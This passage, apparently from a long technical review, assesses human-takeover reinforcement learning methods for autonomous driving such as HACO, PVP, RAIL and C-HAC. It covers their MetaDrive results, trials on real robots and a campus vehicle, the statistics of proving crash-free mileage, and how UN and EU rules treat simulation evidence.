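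Neither paper tested a takeover method, and neither shows that the HACO, PVP or RAIL results have this fault. The September paper attributes the remainders to the evaluation procedure, so another team's code may not work the same way. Li and colleagues describe separate sets of 50 training and 50 test scenes for HACO. If those sets overlapped, a supervisor would have taught the agent on maps also used to test it, and its score would partly reflect memory. Researchers with access to the original code could check for overlap by printing the number of every scene the simulator loads.

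### Which findings hold up

The safest conclusion is that training with a supervisor involves far fewer total crashes than standard reinforcement learning. This holds for every takeover method in all three sets of experiments, which used different people and devices. Even HACO's poor keyboard run had 130 violations, while TD3, the unsupervised method with the fewest, had 1,740, a difference too large to plausibly be noise.

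The size of the advantage is much less certain. SAC had 36 times as many training violations as PVP in the keyboard experiments and about 250 times as many in the C-HAC experiments. These ratios also depend on training SAC for a million steps. If SAC reached a similar success rate earlier, a fair count would include only the violations up to that point.

The advantage can disappear when violations are counted per step. HACO's keyboard run had 3.3 violations per thousand steps and PVP had 1.9, compared with 2.8 for SAC. SAC's average includes long stretches after it had learned to drive, so its rate over the first 40,000 steps was probably much higher. Showing that a supervisor makes each minute of early training safer would require comparing those minutes directly.

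Large differences between takeover methods are also fairly credible when they recur. IWR beat HG-DAgger in all three sets of experiments. PVP beat IWR by 39 points in its own developers' tests, but by only 11 in the C-HAC group's. Both rankings make sense, since IWR keeps data that HG-DAgger discards and PVP also learns from rejected actions.

The published scores cannot show whether HACO, HAIM-DRL or RAIL produces the best driver, or which of them is safest to train. They also cannot show how PVP ranks against these three. PVP beat HACO by a wide margin with a keyboard, but its 81% with a steering wheel is close to HACO's original 83%.

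### A comparison that could rank them

A sound comparison would give every method the same simulator version, scenes, control device, amount of human time and tuning effort. Each supervisor would train an agent with every method, in random order and without knowing which was which. Researchers could then compare the methods within each person, so that a skilled driver would not give one method an advantage. With ten people, four methods and 50-minute sessions, the supervision would take about 33 hours. That is a lot for one study with volunteers, but much less than the 1,700 hours needed to confirm a difference of one violation.

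The results should include every run, with a code identifying the person, not only an average. Readers would also need the number of steps the person drove, the number of separate takeovers, and the violations up to the point where each agent first reached a chosen success rate. The table should mark any baseline taken from an earlier paper. An agent with shields would need separate tests with them on and off.

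Reliably telling 83% from 85% would take about 5,300 test drives per agent. At 500 steps per drive and MetaDrive's reported 300 frames per second, those drives would take only about two and a half hours on an ordinary PC, assuming one frame per step. The generator can supply a new map for every drive, and a published list of scene numbers would let others confirm that none of the test scenes appeared in training.

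## From simulator scores to safety on real roads

Even a fair ranking of these methods in MetaDrive would show only which agent drives best in that simulator. Two teams have used takeover learning outside the simulator, one with small robots and the other with a vehicle on campus roads.

### Training on real machines

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) adapts PVP to two robots, a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. The adapted method, PVP4Real, keeps PVP's +1 and −1 labels, reward-free TD loss and balanced batches, and adds a behaviour-cloning loss that pulls the policy towards the person's actions. A person with a joystick supervised each robot for 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes, though hardware and computing delays made sessions last up to 15 minutes.

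In the first task, the delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past fixed obstacles and people who sometimes walked into its path. It navigated using only colour and depth images. The researchers compared it with a robot trained by behavioural cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving, and gave each robot 20 trials per test.

| Corridor test | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
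|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Emergency stop | 100% | 60% |

In the second task, both robots followed a person around an empty parking lot at a distance of about four metres. A robot failed if it lost the person, came within one metre or fell more than five metres behind. The Go2 succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns it had not been shown in training. The cloned policy failed every time on those turns. The delivery robot succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on how the person walked.

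These are large gains for seven minutes of supervision. But even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, which would be far too high for an emergency stop. Peng and colleagues do not report the robots' speeds. They also compared PVP4Real only with cloning on the robots, so the trials do not show whether it beats HG-DAgger or the original PVP outside a simulator.

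*From Learning to Mastery* describes training a vehicle from scratch in real traffic, among pedestrians, bicycles and cars on roads at Tianjin University. The method, H-DSAC, is the distributional version of PVP that C-HAC uses as its human-guided stage. A driver could override the vehicle at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The vehicle chose an action ten times a second.

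For the first 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still oscillated. Takeovers jumped around 50,000 steps, when the team introduced more complex scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. They fell again by 60,000. By 80,000 steps, after about 2 hours and 13 minutes of driving, the vehicle completed its training route without help. It also drove a second route that it had not trained on, passing an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and crossing a busy intersection.

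The trial shows that a real vehicle can learn a short route from takeovers in an afternoon. It doesn't provide a crash rate, because the paper doesn't report the number of collisions, test drives or kilometres driven. The paper also omits speeds and shows takeovers only as a curve. It therefore supports its claim of low safety costs with numbers only for the simulator. The trial also didn't test any other method on the vehicle.

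Both teams also ran their algorithms in MetaDrive, but they trained new policies for the real machines, so the trials cannot show how much a policy trained in a simulator gets worse on a road. To measure that, a team would have to run the same trained policy through the same manoeuvres in both places. Kelly and colleagues came closer with HG-DAgger, which they tested in simulation and then in a real car, although the car's obstacles were virtual.

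### Where the simulator differs from the road

Other traffic is the most obvious difference between the simulator and real roads. MetaDrive's cars follow rules, and its 2021 scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists. At Tianjin, takeovers jumped when the harder scenes began, even though the vehicle had already practised for 83 minutes, which suggests how much other traffic matters. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, estimates that human drivers covering the same distance as its cars would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries. About 15% of these would have involved the road users missing from MetaDrive's scenes, with 93 involving pedestrians and 65 involving cyclists.

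Simulated drivers are also unusually attentive. In MetaDrive, the cars behind the agent use a formula to keep their distance, so they should rarely run into it. On a real road, a distracted driver might hit a HACO agent that stops for no reason. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of the roughly 180 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, regardless of who was at fault.

The agent also gets a cleaner view of the road in the simulator. MetaDrive computes distance readings from the exact positions of objects. The Tianjin vehicle used the same format of 240 readings, but its software had to detect the obstacles first. If a detector misses a cyclist, the readings show open road, and the agent has no other way to know that someone is there. Detectors can miss objects even when nothing is broken. In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) changed the type, colour and orientation of objects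 in simulated scenes. The average precision of a lidar-based car detector, a score that reflects both missed cars and false alarms, fell from about 87% to 60%. A detector that also used camera images fell from about 77% to 62%. The researchers chose the changes to cause errors, so precision should fall less in ordinary traffic.

Evidence on vehicle dynamics is thinner. MetaDrive has a physics engine, but a real car's response also depends on its tyres, load and brakes. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, a car moving at 10 m/s travels three metres before it begins to slow, so an agent that learned with instant brakes would start braking three metres too late. The two robots in the parking lot moved differently, and their results on left-hand curves were 100% and 80%. With 20 trials each, that gap could be chance, and the robots also had different cameras and were trained separately.

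The safety environment also contains far more hazards than a normal street. People driving in the HACO experiments averaged 0.16 violations per drive. Judging by the returns, a drive is about a third of a kilometre, so they committed one violation every two kilometres. On US roads in 2022, police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or one every 490,000 kilometres, according to figures cited by Waymo. The simulator's rate is more than 200,000 times as high. Much of the difference comes from MetaDrive's broad definition of a violation, so violations per drive can't be converted into crashes per kilometre on a road and are useful at most for comparing agents within the simulator.

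The last difference is that a supervisor at a screen risks nothing by waiting to see whether the agent will recover, while one in the car might take over much earlier. Earlier takeovers could make training safer, but in Spencer and colleagues' simulations, takeovers that came too early taught the agent less. People in the car can also react late, as drivers often did in the takeovers that Ren and colleagues collected on real roads.

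Keeping the supervisor attentive is a separate problem. The Tianjin driver had to be ready for over two hours, about twice as long as the PVP supervisors. By the end the vehicle needed no help, which is probably when attention is hardest to maintain. The paper does not report reaction times or any other measure of attention. A useful experiment would have the same people supervise the same agent at a screen and on a closed track, and would record where they looked and how many seconds remained before a collision each time they took over.

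### Ordinary scenes and dangerous ones

An agent's rank can also depend on which scenes the test contains. Xu and colleagues trained four agents in ordinary CARLA traffic and then tested them in dangerous situations, such as a car running a red light. The tests covered eight types of situation, based on crash patterns summarised by the US road safety agency NHTSA, with ten routes for each.

Four programs generated the details of the scenarios, some by searching for starting positions or paths of other road users that would make a car crash. This produced 3,140 scenarios, and Xu and colleagues kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the four agents had a collision. They combined ten measures, including collisions, red lights run and route completion, into an overall score, where higher is better.

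| Agent | Score in ordinary scenes | Score in dangerous scenes | Collisions per dangerous scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 0.83 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 0.78 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 0.60 |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.78 |

SAC, TD3 and PPO were practically tied in ordinary scenes, but PPO had by far the fewest collisions in dangerous ones. SAC came first in ordinary scenes and last in dangerous ones, which Xu and colleagues describe as a trade-off between the two. Because the ordinary scores were so close, it is safer to conclude that an ordinary test can miss a large difference between agents.

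SAC may have ranked last partly because of how the test was designed. When a program searching for dangerous scenes needed an agent to practice against, Xu and colleagues used SAC, so some scenes may exploit weaknesses specific to SAC. They also selected scenes based on crashes by the same algorithms they later ranked. The collision rates of 0.60 to 0.83 therefore apply to scenes chosen for collisions and don't represent collision rates on real roads.

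The average also hides differences between types of danger. PPO had the lowest score of all four agents in the lane-changing and vehicle-passing scenes (0.43 in both). If those scenes made up more than about 62% of dangerous encounters, as they might on a motorway, TD3 would score higher overall than PPO. A single safety score therefore depends on how often each danger occurs where the car will drive. Risk can vary widely between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

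MetaDrive's safety test has no traffic designed to cause a crash. HACO, HAIM-DRL and RAIL score nearly the same on it, but there could still be a gap between them like the one between PPO and SAC, with any of the three ahead.

### How many miles without a crash

Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of crashing on any one drive. The chance that it completes $n$ independent drives without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with such a record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

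$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 50 test drives without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is 5.8%, or about one crash in every 17 drives. No agent in the MetaDrive comparisons has come close to completing 50 drives without a crash, and even that record would be only weak evidence that an agent is safe.

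The same formula applies to miles driven. The table lists how far a car would have to drive without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human rate. This distance grows as the event gets rarer. The first two human rates are Waymo's benchmarks for the areas where it operates.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
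| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

Fifty MetaDrive drives cover about ten miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the requirement of 275 million miles without a death to an analysis for the RAND Corporation. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. In the analysis, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale.

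Their calculation assumes nothing is known about the car beforehand. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that nobody would build a car that way, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified before it. Suppose only two death rates are possible, 0.5 or 5 per 100 million miles, and the car has driven 50 million miles without a death. The chance of that record is 78% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one. Engineers who initially gave the lower rate a 50% chance should now give it 90%, while those who gave it 10% should now give it only 51%. Good simulations and track tests can justify a higher starting point, but only if there is reason to believe them.

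Waymo now has enough road data to compare its cars directly with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with Waymo's human benchmark, they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 180 against 1,020) and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (3 against 58). Chance cannot plausibly explain either difference. Even the upper end of the 95% interval for a count of three, about nine, is less than a sixth of 58. The main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths.

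Waymo did this analysis itself, though it used public crash reports and published methods. The human figures come from police records, and Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but could not adjust for the time of day. The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, and the human drivers include drunk ones. None of these limits seems large enough to explain a fivefold difference, but the result applies only to those streets and that system. It shows how much driving is needed to support a credible claim about road safety, but it is not evidence that HACO, PVP or RAIL is safe on real roads.

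### What simulators are good for

At MetaDrive's reported speed, a thousand ordinary PCs could simulate 275 million miles of driving in about 26 days. That would give a precise estimate of how often the agent crashes in MetaDrive, but not of how often it would crash in a real city, even with more simulated driving.

Simulators are much better at exposing bad policies than at showing that a policy is safe. If an agent crashes on 10% of its drives, the chance that 50 drives reveal no crash is only 0.5%. If it crashes on 1% of them, the chance is 61%, so a clean record over 50 drives is weak evidence of safety. An agent that hits parked cars despite having their exact positions is unlikely to do better with a dirty sensor in the rain. Occasionally the simulator itself may be at fault, so failures are worth checking in the recording. The HACO variants that drove off the road or never set off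 could be rejected without testing them in a real car.

The ability to test dangerous scenes safely is another strong argument for simulators. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical situations arise about once every 30,000 miles. At that rate, a car would have to drive about 70 million miles to meet as many as their benchmark contains. Their four agents had roughly 7,000 collisions in those scenes, and nobody was hurt. In a simulator, unlike on a road, engineers can also rerun the exact scene in which an old version of the software crashed and see whether the new version avoids the crash, provided that they keep both the traffic and the map the same.

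Xu and colleagues still consider track tests necessary before anyone deploys a driving algorithm, because their simulation cannot exactly reproduce real conditions.

### What regulators require of a simulation

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules are a Global Technical Regulation and a corresponding UN Regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the technical regulation, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

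The proposed rules allow simulation as evidence, but not on its own. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, says manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. After launch, they must keep monitoring their vehicles and report what they find. The rules set no target equivalent to a success rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative explained in the forum's discussions that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

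According to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also requires manufacturers to document what their simulation tools can be used for, along with the tools' limits, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any mismatch between simulated and real tests. rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in emphasising these duties, but the UN already has similar principles for simpler systems. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, where a human remains responsible for the car, has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

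If a car needs 18 metres to brake from 40 km/h on a track but only 15 metres in the simulator, the manufacturer would have to record the three-metre error and find its cause. Until then, a simulated stop with two metres to spare should count as a probable collision. The HACO, PVP and RAIL papers do not compare MetaDrive with a real car in this way. As algorithm research they did not need to, but without such a comparison their scores could not serve as evidence in a safety case.

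The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on fixed routes between two points, and in automated parking. It calls for criteria to assess a manufacturer's results, particularly those from virtual tools. The scenarios must include ordinary traffic, rare critical situations and technical failures. MetaDrive's standard test contains only some of these, though RAIL's interference tests are a small step towards covering technical failures.

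The 2022 text also defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. HACO's agent would fail such a comparison even inside the simulator, because it committed about five times as many violations per drive as people did. C-HAC's agent committed fewer violations than the people in its own table, so it would pass, but only on MetaDrive's roads and among its simulated drivers.
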